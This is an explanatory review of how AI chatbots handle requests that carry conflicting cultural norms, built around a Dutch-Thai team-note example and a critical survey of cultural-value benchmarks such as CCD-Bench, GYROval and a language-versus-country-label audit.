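# How AI models handle conflicting cultural and regional norms in a single request

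## When one request carries incompatible norms

People ask AI chatbots to help them write to colleagues abroad or to explain a host's customs. Customs differ between countries, and a single request can involve two customs when no answer can satisfy both. The response then depends partly on what the model learned about each place, and partly on training and instructions that the user never sees.

Suppose a manager's team, split between Amsterdam and Bangkok, has drawn up a project plan with serious faults. The manager asks a chatbot to write one note about the plan for the whole team, and tells it to be blunt, as is usual in the Netherlands, and to respect Thai etiquette on criticism.

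There are reasons for both instructions. The Cultural Atlas is an online reference on customs and communication, created in 2016 by the Australian broadcaster SBS and two partners. In *Dutch Culture*, the Atlas's profile of the Netherlands, Scroope writes that a Dutch colleague is likely to disagree openly and point out your errors, because the Dutch think softened words only obscure the meaning. Criticizing an idea does not harm the business relationship. Politeness can even backfire, because Dutch listeners often distrust too much of it, Scroope notes.

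Scroope's *Thai Culture* describes nearly the opposite. Pointing out someone's error or criticising them can shame them and make them lose face, which the Cultural Atlas' *Glossary* defines as a person's reputation, influence, dignity and honour. People who care about face therefore correct others delicately, and indirectly where they can.

Batista (2015), in *Erin Meyer on Culture and Communication*, summarises the business writer's contrast between direct and indirect cultures. In a direct culture, critics give a negative message without positive ones to soften it, and may do so in front of a group, while in an indirect culture people wrap the negative message in positive ones. A single paragraph cannot do both. Because the whole team will read the manager's note, any criticism in it is criticism in front of a group.

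The norms conflict only over how the manager should raise the faults. Thais expect the person of higher status to open a difficult conversation, Scroope writes, so the manager is the right person to do it. Thai speakers also have a set phrase, roughly "if you will allow me to be frank", which partly excuses a direct remark, and according to Scroope people who know each other well accept bluntness. A Bangkok office that has worked with this manager for ten years might not mind a note that would deeply embarrass a newer team. The manager did not say how well they know the office, and the model can find out only by asking.

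Profiles like these describe tendencies, so a Dutch engineer can hate blunt notes without contradicting the Dutch profile. The Cultural Atlas warns readers not to form expectations of a person based on where they come from, and notes that cultures vary within national borders. It is also written for Australians and uses Australian habits as the point of comparison, so "direct" in the Dutch profile means direct by Australian standards.

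### Norms, values and conflicts between norms

A norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave in a given situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives the example of laughter, which is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. A value is a broad aim, such as harmony or independence, that norms may serve. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas norms usually refer to particular ones.

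The distinction matters for the manager's note. Honesty and respect are values that a Dutch and a Thai colleague could both sincerely hold. If the manager had asked only for an "honest and respectful" note, the request would not have forced a choice. The conflict arises when somebody has to write the sentence about the faulty schedule, because the two groups expect different sentences.

A norm conflict is a case in which one response cannot satisfy all the norms that a request brings in. If a manager would accept two notes instead of one, there is no conflict. A model can also miss a real conflict. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and a model that underestimates the differences between Amsterdam and Bangkok may be less likely to detect that the two instructions conflict.

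### Five kinds of conflict

Norms can collide in a request in at least five ways:

- Two named cultures. The manager wants one note that is blunt by Dutch custom and indirect by Thai custom.
- A person's preference against local custom. An employee in Bangkok who dislikes hints wants to tell a senior colleague outright that his figures are wrong.
- A stated norm against what the model knows. A user asserts that people in Thailand generally criticise each other directly, and asks for feedback to match (a case very close to one in CultureLens, the benchmark that Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built).
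- Cues that disagree. A user who mentions having a Thai passport writes in Dutch and asks how to turn down a colleague's proposal.
- A deployer's regional rule against the user's expectation. A company instructs the assistant in its Thai offices never to criticise named staff, and a Dutch employee on secondment there asks it for a frank appraisal of a colleague's work.

A stated norm is a norm asserted in the prompt, whether or not it is true of the place named. A cultural cue is anything in a request that suggests a culture, such as its language, a named country, or a described practice.

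These cases differ in whether the user can see the conflict. The manager put both norms into the request and presumably knows that they conflict. The passport holder may not realize that both Dutch and Thai customs are relevant, and the employee on secondment cannot see the company's rule. A real request can also involve more than one kind of conflict. The manager's "Be blunt, as is usual in the Netherlands" states a norm that the Cultural Atlas supports. If the manager had mixed up the two countries, the request would also have contained a conflict between a stated norm and the model's knowledge.

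Language is a particularly unreliable cue to a user's customs. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) discusses Luxembourg, which has three official languages and a large workforce that commutes daily from France, Belgium and Germany. Its legal system works only in French, so a model can infer almost nothing about a user's own customs from a request in French for help with a legal letter there.

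### Who asks such questions

*Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often people ask chatbots cultural questions. It reports a survey with 60 usable responses from students who had not studied in any other foreign country before the United States. Of the 60, 56 had used conversational AI to help them adapt, and 46 of those 56 (82%) had used it for socio-cultural matters, a category that covers writing, speaking and accent as well as unfamiliar etiquette.

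Some of the uses are similar to the manager's. One student drafted a message to her teammates and had the chatbot correct it before she sent it. Another asked how to approach a professor, and liked being able to learn what people do without asking them or having to "be a creep" and watch.

The students' satisfaction with AI help on socio-cultural matters averaged 3.49 on a five-point scale, the lowest of four areas, compared with 3.88 for academic work. These differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence on its own. The evidence on usefulness is stronger, because students found AI significantly more useful for academic tasks than for socio-cultural ones.

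Forty-six participants wrote to the chatbot only in English, and two only in their native language. For most of the students, then, the language of the request pointed towards the host country, even if they had grown up with different customs. Changing language did not always solve this. One Chinese student found the Chinese model DeepSeek condescending in a way that recalled social dynamics at home.

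The sample is small, consists mostly of graduate students, and was recruited largely through social media and the researchers' own contacts. Nourian and colleagues also did not count how many requests contained conflicting norms. Their figures show that people between two cultures routinely consult chatbots about social life, where one would expect such conflicts.

### What a model can do with the note

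Suppose the worst fault in the plan is that the schedule leaves no time for testing. The manager could receive any of the following.

| Response | What the manager would get |
|---|---|
| Follow one norm | By Dutch custom, a note that opens "This schedule is wrong. It leaves no time for testing" and adds no praise |
| Combine the norms | A note that thanks the team, asks leave to be frank, and then states in one plain sentence that testing is missing |
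| Write separate versions | A plain note for Amsterdam and a gentler one for Bangkok, both listing the same faults |
| Flag the conflict | A draft with a line above it warning that wording blunt enough for Amsterdam may cost someone in Bangkok face |
| Ask | A question before any draft: if the note cannot suit both offices, which reader matters more? |
| Give a bland answer | A note that praises everyone's effort and suggests "further attention to some areas" |

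Deference means following one of the conflicting norms in a request, with or without saying so. Flagging means telling the user that the norms conflict. A bland answer is so general or hedged that it offends no one and does not help the user decide.

A model can combine several of these responses. It can flag the conflict and still follow the Dutch norm, or write two versions and ask which one to keep. A combined note and a bland one may look alike because both open with thanks, but only the combined note would let a reader in either city learn that the schedule has no time for testing. All of the responses have drawbacks, even the two that seem safest. Writing separate versions doesn't meet the manager's request for one note, and asking a question delays the note.

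Plum and colleagues propose criteria for competent handling. They define cultural reasoning as the capacity to select and justify interpretations or actions that depend on culture-specific norms, given a place and a context. When several cultural frames apply, they want the model to reconcile them explicitly, in the form "do X because Y takes precedence in setting S". For the manager, that might read, "I put the faults first and in plain words because the team has to fix the schedule this week, and I named no one because the whole team will read this." They also give credit for acknowledging variation within a culture and for asking the user to clarify.

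The criteria come from a position paper, which proposes them without reporting test results. They are also loose, because a response needs to meet only one of the six, and one of them is applying a local norm correctly to the situation described. A note written entirely in the Dutch style, with no mention of Bangkok, could therefore qualify. To measure how models handle conflicting norms, an evaluator would have to make explicit reconciliation a separate requirement.

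### Training and standing instructions

Some features of the note come from the model's training and have nothing to do with this manager. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Then, in post-training, they train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers that people or other models rate more highly. Post-training shapes the model's behavior, including how much it softens criticism and how readily it goes along with a user's claim about a country. A model that learns to cushion bad news at this stage will also do so in notes to Amsterdam.

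The company that deploys a model can then add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Developers generally train models to give these instructions priority over the user's. If the manager's employer has included "keep a warm and encouraging tone with all staff" in its system prompt, the note will favour Bangkok's norms and the manager will not know why.

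### The surveys behind the tests

Researchers need a record of what people in different cultures think before they can say that a model leans towards one culture. Much of the research takes that record from three bodies of work that all began decades before today's AI chatbots.

The World Values Survey gives the same questionnaire to national samples. Since 1981 it has covered more than 90 countries and subjects such as religion, democratisation, gender equality and well-being, according to the European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*. Seven waves are complete, and an eighth began in January 2024, with work planned into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. A joint file for 2017 to 2022 combines the seventh wave with data from a sister project, the European Values Study, and holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92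 countries or regions.

GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) is more relevant to the manager's situation. Robert House founded it in 1991, and its researchers study how a society's culture relates to leadership in its organisations, according to GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*. They sorted 62 countries into ten clusters. Virkus, in *Leadership Dimensions*, lists four for Europe (Latin, Nordic, Germanic and Eastern), two for Asia (Southern and Confucian), and one each for the Anglo countries, Latin America, the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The Netherlands is in the Germanic Europe cluster with Austria, Germany and Switzerland. This cluster scores especially high on assertiveness, according to GLOBE's *Germanic Europe*. That fits the manager's picture of Dutch bluntness, although the score covers all four countries together.

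Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic values that people across cultures recognise, including self-direction, tradition, benevolence and conformity. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Conformity, which for Schwartz includes holding back from what would upset others, is opposite self-direction. The Thai norm on criticism serves conformity fairly directly.

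All three work mostly at the level of values and broad cultural traits. A high national score for conformity does not show whether a manager may write "this schedule is wrong" to twelve people at once. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used, is more specific. More than 25,000 participants in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours are in each of 10 situations.

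## What cultural value benchmarks measure, and which cultures models favour

Researchers use surveys like these, and reference works like the Cultural Atlas, to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that they put to many models and score in the same way. Some benchmarks measure what a model knows about a culture. Others measure its default leaning, meaning the culture whose norms it follows when the request doesn't indicate which to use. Hardly any include questions that require the model to handle two cultures' norms at once, as the manager's note does.

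### Testing one culture at a time

Six benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 come up again and again in this literature.

- GlobalOpinionQA (2023) compares a model's answers to opinion questions with the distribution of people's answers around the world, according to *CultureForest* (2026), a later benchmark.
- CDEval (2024) consists of everyday scenarios with two options, which stand for opposite ends of a value dimension such as individualism. GPT-4 leaned towards individualism and the Chinese models Baichuan-13B and Qwen-7B leaned more towards the group, as Rahman and Salam (2026) note in *CCD-Bench*.
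- WorldValuesBench (2024) turns the World Values Survey into millions of examples in which a model has to predict how a person of a given background answered.
- CulturalBench (2024) tests cultural knowledge of 45 regions with questions that people wrote. Rahman and Salam count 1,227 questions in its first version, and *CultureForest* lists 1,696 for the version of 2025.
- BLEnD (2024) has about 52,600 question-and-answer pairs on everyday life in 16 countries and 13 languages.
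- NormAd (2025) covers national etiquette, such as the Chilean norm that guests may come a little late to a party but not to a business meeting. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), who reuse its norms in *Cultural Compass*, class it as a multiple-choice test.

A model could get every Dutch question and every Thai question right and still handle the manager's note badly. Knowledge questions have an answer key that records what people in one country do or think. The Dutch key would favour a blunt note and the Thai key an indirect one. Neither key helps with the choice between them, which depends on who will read the note and what the manager most needs from it. CDEval has no answer key, since both of its options are legitimate, but each scenario sets one abstract value against its opposite and includes no Dutch or Thai reader whom the answer could offend.

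Knowing a norm does not guarantee that a model will use it, even within a single culture. Each of the 5,378 questions in *CultureForest* rests on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. *CultureForest* counts a norm as known only if the model accepts it and rejects its negation. GPT-5.2 did best of the leading models when they had to judge each possible answer separately, although it knew the smallest share of the norms. Stating the norms in the prompt raised the models' scores but left the ranking of the leading models largely unchanged. All three norms in a question come from the same country, so the benchmark does not test conflicts between countries' norms.

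### Closer to real situations

Guo, Jiang and colleagues tried to test contact between cultures in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (December 2025). Their benchmark, SAGE, starts from 210 concepts and how their Chinese and Spanish versions match or differ. The Chinese *guójiā*, for example, can correspond to *nación* or to *estado*, which have different legal and symbolic meanings. *Yuán* has no real Spanish equivalent, and Guo and colleagues warn against treating it as *destino*. They made 4,530 questions from these concepts, half in Chinese and half in Spanish, set in 15 kinds of situation such as art exhibitions and food festivals.

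Scores on SAGE were low. Without extra cultural information, the best average was 0.41, which GPT-4o reached in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 in Chinese but only 0.25 in Spanish. A lack of cultural knowledge can't explain all of the low scores. A fifth of the questions are true-or-false, so guessing on those alone would earn about 0.10 overall, yet a small Llama model averaged 0.04 in Chinese. This may be because Guo and colleagues counted missing replies as wrong. SAGE also still uses reference answers and scoring rubrics. It can show whether a model understands why a Chinese and a Spanish speaker misread each other, but the model never has to decide whose reading should prevail.

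Earlier benchmarks cover norms among people, such as the Singaporean norm of addressing the eldest in a household politely. *Cultural Compass*, by Cheng and colleagues, adds norms for how users expect an AI to behave towards them. Some norms apply to both kinds of interaction, such as the Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited.

The split matters for the manager's request because a model could follow one kind of norm and break the other. If the manager is Thai, for example, the model could draft a tactful note to Bangkok but tell the manager in the same response that the first draft was rude and incompetent. The expectations can also differ in strength. Cheng and colleagues point out that people may want more deference from an AI than from another person.

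To test this distinction, Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm. They varied what the user wanted (a recommendation, a point of view, a piece of writing or an explanation), how the norm came into play, and whether the prompt named the country. One model identified the relevant norms and another judged whether the answer broke them. Gemini 2 Flash broke norms among people in 22% of cases when the prompt didn't name the country and 16% when it did. Naming the country raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 4% to 7% and left GPT-4o's at 15%. It barely changed how often any of the three broke norms for talking to an AI.

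All three models broke fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China or South Korea. This result is only suggestive, because no human experts checked the judging models, and a judge with gaps in its knowledge of Korean norms could distort the comparison. Each prompt also starts from one norm of one country. In some prompts the user challenges that norm, but none is built around a conflict between two countries' norms.

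For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in value questionnaires, including one based on Schwartz's ten values. They then chose realistic situations that they considered culturally revealing, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the response they thought right. They did this once for their own view and once for what they believed their community expects. The resulting dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 6,000 situations.

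The questionnaires were poor predictors of what participants prioritised in concrete situations. When a participant ranked one value above another in a concrete case, their questionnaire gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about their own path in life. Someone who endorses conformity on a questionnaire may therefore still give quite independent career advice. If this holds for people, there is little reason to trust a model's questionnaire answers to predict how it will word a note to Bangkok.

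Re3Culture also indicates how much values vary within a culture. Using Schwartz's values, Yao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A benchmark with a single "Japanese answer" therefore leaves out nearly as much variation as it measures.

*CC-Mediation* (2026) simulates a conflict between two parties. Models play two characters with different cultural profiles, who chat about neutral matters until an instruction makes them disagree over a sensitive topic. The benchmark then tests how well models recognise the stage of the conflict and mediate. This is closer to the manager's problem than any quiz, but a mediator can speak to each side in turn, while the manager needs one text that both sides will read.

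### CCD-Bench: ten answers to the same dilemma

CCD-Bench tests how models choose when cultures give different but equally defensible advice, such as whether a family should divide its responsibilities by merit, by age or equally between the sexes. Rahman and Salam took 2,953 questions from CDEval and kept the 2,204 open-ended ones that seemed likely to draw different advice in different cultures. They then dropped 22 whose answers were too alike, which left 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, wellness, lifestyle, science and the arts.

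OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote ten one-sentence answers to each dilemma, one for each GLOBE cluster. The prompt described each cluster's values and barred any mention of the culture in the answer. Software flagged answers that shared too much wording, and o3 rewrote them. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer then checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster, did not name it, and differed in meaning from the other nine. Finally, 17 widely used models each picked one answer per dilemma and explained the choice, without being told which culture each answer represented.

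The order of options can sway a model's choice, so Rahman and Salam balanced it with a Latin square, here a set of ten orderings in which each cluster's answer appears once in each position. Over ten dilemmas, the Nordic answer comes first once, second once, and so on down to tenth. A model that always picked the first answer would thus give each cluster 10% of its choices, so this habit could not be mistaken for a cultural preference. The models did pick the first answer somewhat too often, but the effect of position was negligible for every cluster.

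| GLOBE cluster | Average share of choices across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia, Confucian Asia | 33.2% together, or about 8.3% each |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

A model picking at random would choose each cluster's answer 10% of the time. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in all seven domains, with its highest share in family matters (23.9%) and its lowest in lifestyle (15.6%). No model chose the answer for Eastern Europe, or the one for the Middle East and North Africa, more than 8.2% of the time.

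Rahman and Salam measure how evenly a model spreads its choices with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{10} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the model's choices that go to cluster $c$. A model that always chose the Nordic answer would score 0, and one that chose all ten clusters equally often would score $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32. Command R had the highest entropy, at 3.28. The average shares in the table give an entropy of roughly 3.2, which is about as varied as an even choice among nine options. The Nordic lean is very consistent but not overwhelming, since the average model chose a different cluster four times out of five.

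The second measure concerns the explanations. Rahman and Salam call it the pluralism rate:

$$R_{\text{plural}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

$I_i$ is 1 if explanation $i$ cites at least two of GLOBE's nine value dimensions and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of explanations. The rate, or the share of explanations that cite at least two dimensions, was 87.9% overall, ranging from 68.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 98.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

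The pluralism measure is easy to satisfy because an explanation only has to cite two or more of GLOBE's dimensions, which the prompt invited the models to do. The most common pair was future orientation and performance orientation, which appeared in 20.6% of the explanations that cited several dimensions. These two barely conflict, so "plan ahead and you'll reach your goals" would count as pluralism even if the explanation never mentioned that anyone might object to the advice. Rahman and Salam themselves call the pluralism shallow. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest pluralism rate and also chose Nordic answers more often than any other model.

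The paper gives two sets of rates for assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. The abstract puts attention to both below 3%, and Rahman and Salam kept this figure in the version that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2026. The results section gives the share of explanations that mention each dimension, which is 5.2% for assertiveness and 5.7% for gender egalitarianism. The lower figures, 2.6% and 2.7%, are their shares of all the mentions of dimensions in explanations that cite several. The higher figure is the better measure of how often a model brings up assertiveness.

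The rate is low either way. Rahman and Salam compare it with a chance rate of 11%, or one dimension in nine, but that figure would be right only if each explanation cited a single dimension. Most cite at least two, so chance is closer to 20%, and the models cite assertiveness even less, relative to chance, than the comparison suggests.

It is hard to predict from the table how blunt a model would make the manager's note. Models chose answers from the Germanic cluster, which includes the Netherlands, more often than answers from the Southern Asia cluster, which includes Thailand. This suggests the note would be blunt. But models also favoured consensus-seeking Nordic advice and hardly ever appealed to assertiveness, the GLOBE dimension closest to Dutch bluntness, so they might soften it.

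### Doubts about the Nordic result

o3 wrote all 21,820 answers in CCD-Bench, so a "Nordic" answer is what o3 wrote when given GLOBE's description of Nordic Europe. If o3 wrote more sensible or more specific advice for that cluster, the other models may have picked it for its quality rather than its values. People's preferences also mix the two. Yao and colleagues studied conversations about values and controversial topics in which users explained why they preferred one chatbot response to another. Users cited helpfulness in 55.7% of the explanations and agreement on values in only 11.4%.

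o3 may also not represent all ten regions accurately. When Yao and colleagues had models play members of the four Asian cultures, the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled some groups, such as younger adults, more than others. Six reviewers can remove absurd answers, but they can't judge from experience whether the answers fit 62 societies. A fairly easy check would be to have a different model, or preferably people from each cluster, write the answers and see whether the Nordic lean remains.

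Rahman and Salam don't report how people chose on the same dilemmas either. Their 10% benchmark is the rate expected from random picking, which is not how we expect people to choose advice. If readers in Cairo and Warsaw also chose the Nordic answer a fifth of the time, the result would reflect the answers more than the models.

The abstract describes the models' outlook as Western-centric, but the table only partly supports this. Sub-Saharan Africa came third, slightly ahead of the Anglo cluster, and Eastern Europe came last. A preference for egalitarian, consensual advice would fit the figures better than a preference for the West itself. A model's country of origin didn't predict much either. Models from the same developer made similar choices, but the two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, fell into different groups. The prompts were all in English, but on this evidence, a company that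 wants a model with East Asian defaults can't assume a Chinese one will have them.

Rahman and Salam also left out specialised reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Longer reasoning might lead a model to identify several defensible answers, or it might only produce better arguments for the Nordic one. *CultureForest* found that longer reasoning improved the use of cultural norms only modestly, but it measured accuracy within one culture, so its results don't show whether a model prefers one culture over another.

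### Do newer models lean the same way?

The 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated CCD-Bench on the several generations of successors released since. The nearest later test is *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scenarios with two options. One option is more obedient or more religious, and the other is more emancipative or more secular.

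Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for both emancipative and secular choices, whatever role the scenario gave it. GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter for emancipative choices. Claude 4 Sonnet had been the extreme case in CCD-Bench too, so there may be a lasting difference between developers. Choices also depended on the role. On average, models took the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted as the user's agent. A model might approve of an employee contradicting the boss, for example, but decline to write the email for them.

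*GYROval* lacks CCD-Bench's safeguard against order effects. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify the options automatically, the emancipative or secular one came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look liberal. The researchers cite a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but their records don't include its sample size or results. They plan a rerun with the order balanced.

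Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used survey questions instead of scenarios in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked 12 models ten questions and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts societies by how traditional or secular they are and how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models, all fell on the self-expression side. The lean therefore appears in the same direction with a different method and in at least one model newer than those in CCD-Bench.

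The exact positions are much less reliable. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much the answer varied between repeated runs and between rewordings, and divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42%) the result was above 1, so the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings of a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable. It is reasonable to say that models as a group lean towards self-expression, but a claim that one model is "more Swedish" than another needs far better evidence than most papers offer.

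A single position can also hide reversals on particular issues. Johnson (2026) tested Google's older model PaLM and found that its answers on whether one would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Dutch. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson argues for reporting distributions of answers rather than single verdicts.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests still newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on how accurately they place 40 countries on the same map and track changes over time. This is different from measuring which cultures the models favour, because a model could place Thailand and the Netherlands perfectly and still follow Dutch norms in every note it writes.

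### What a forced choice leaves out

CCD-Bench and *GYROval* both use forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the given options. In an open-ended test, the model writes its own answer, which people or another model then judge. Forced choice is cheap to run, easy to score and good at exposing a lean that polite prose might hide. Its basic defect for norm conflicts is that it permits only one of the responses open to the manager's chatbot, which is to follow a single norm. A model that would have combined the norms, written two versions, flagged the conflict or asked a question has to pick a side, and its score looks the same as that of a model that never noticed the conflict.

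Rahman and Salam recommend that models present several options, explain the trade-offs and label the values behind each, so that users can decide for themselves. But their benchmark, CCD-Bench, could not detect a model that did so. The strongest sign of awareness it can record is a second dimension in the model's explanation.

According to Didenko and colleagues, when CDEval let GPT-4 answer six of the benchmark's questions freely, five of the answers took neither side. Six answers from an old model are weak evidence, but they suggest that a preference measured by forced choice can disappear when the model can answer freely. They don't show whether the five balanced answers were useful or merely bland.

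Studies disagree about the direction of the distortion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, as cited by Didenko and colleagues, found that models' survey answers became closer to random after corrections for option order and labels. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent. In the STONIC benchmark, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04, or practically none. Because these results are so mixed, no simple correction would turn a forced-choice score into a prediction about free writing.

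Even a stable choice does not reveal the reason for it. Yao and colleagues describe a participant from Singapore and one from China who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. They would give the same answer in a forced-choice test, yet they might well disagree about a story that was true but likely to cause unrest. Similarly, two models may both choose a gentle note for Bangkok, one because it is following Thai etiquette and the other because it softens criticism for everybody.

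A test can tell these apart only if it varies the request and lets the model write its own answer. Some newer benchmarks, including CultureLens, include both two-option and open-ended questions. Researchers would still need to score separately whether the model noticed the conflict, which norm it followed, and whether the manager could send the result.

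## How a model infers whose norms apply

In the earlier example, a user who has mentioned a Thai passport writes to the chatbot in Dutch and asks how to turn down a colleague's proposal. The passport suggests an indirect refusal, while the use of Dutch suggests a plain one. Neither cue is conclusive, since the user may have grown up in Utrecht and the colleague could be from anywhere. Unless the model asks the user, its wording will end up giving one cue more weight.

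Researchers find out which by changing one cue at a time while the rest of the request stays the same.

### Declared country and language

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, which put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user's family is pressing for an arranged marriage. In another, the user knows that a manager's decision is wrong but works where people consider open objections disrespectful. The users came from ten countries: Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan.

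The study used four conditions to separate the language of the prompt from a country label, the single sentence "I am from India" or its equivalent. Two other models then scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, with family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

| Language of the prompt | Country label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| Local | No | 3.94 |
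| Local | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

Naming the country in an English prompt lowered the score by about half a point, and switching to the local language without naming the country lowered it by 0.29. In prompts that named the country, the choice of language made almost no difference on average.

The audit also gives these shifts as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores:

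$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores in the two conditions and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. A d of −1 means the average answer moved one standard deviation towards the collectivist end. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Model | d for local language alone (95% interval) | d for country label alone (95% interval) | Change in score from local language when the label is present |
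|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) | +0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) | −0.14 |

The label had the larger effect in all three models, but the intervals are wide because the baseline has only ten answers per model. Claude's interval for the label includes zero. Some of the apparent effect could also come from the judges, whose instructions named a country for every answer, including answers to prompts without a label.

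Nigeria provides a check on this because the audit used English as its local language. The Nigerian prompt without a label is identical to the baseline prompt, and its answers scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 when the judges believed the user was American. The judges' knowledge therefore seems to have mattered little, at least for Nigeria. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the same prompt lowered the score to 3.78.

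India is an exception to the pattern. Answers to Hindi prompts that didn't name India scored 3.15, nearly as low as answers to English prompts that did (3.05). Jeripity Venkata notes that formal Hindi may sound more deferential than casual English regardless of the user's values, and that the prompts were translated with Google Translate.

A label such as "I am from India" probably outweighs the language of the request because users don't need to include it to ask about, say, a job offer, so a model trained to use what people tell it is likely to treat it as relevant. Users have to write in some language, however, and may choose it for reasons unrelated to custom.

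The last column of the table is the cleanest test of language because it compares prompts with the same country and the same label. Claude became slightly more collectivist in the local language, and Gemini became slightly more individualist. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude treats the local language as a sign to defer to local culture, while Gemini associates it with autonomy. The explanation for Gemini is hard to reconcile with its results without a label, where the local language made its advice more collectivist. Perhaps Gemini reacts more to a label in English, where the sentence stands out, than in the local language, which already implies the country. I would not rely much on either explanation, because a change of 0.14 on a five-point scale is small and neither result stays significant after a standard correction for running three tests.

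The audit also compared the advice with World Values Survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than those answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), while users in Japan got advice that was more group-minded than Japanese respondents' answers (−0.43). These gaps are less reliable than the comparisons between conditions. The paper describes rescaling each national average between the end points of the survey question's answer scale, yet it lists Japan at exactly 5.00 on divorce and Nigeria at exactly 1.00. A national average can reach an end point only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The figures look more like positions relative to other countries, which would exaggerate the differences between them.

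Other studies also find that language alone is a weak guide to a country. In *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark on how people in different cultures react emotionally to events, adding the country's name to a prompt without changing its language raised accuracy by between 1% (GPT-4 in Spanish) and 21% (GPT-4 in Hindi). *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared the answers of a model called JEV under Saudi and American personas. When the prompt described no persona, the answers were closer to the American persona's in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language, and Arabic moved them to the midpoint between the two personas' answers in only one. Language does have some influence. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a prompt in Chinese and a stated Chinese identity each made models' survey answers less similar to those of Americans.

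The two cues can also produce different advice. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an online forum about interpersonal problems. For each of 12 languages other than English, the models answered once in that language and once in English "as a native speaker" of it. One user complained that her boyfriend always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested she tell him she hoped he wouldn't hear her feedback as an attack. Its English answer as a Korean speaker suggested she say "we're not solving anything" if he couldn't listen.

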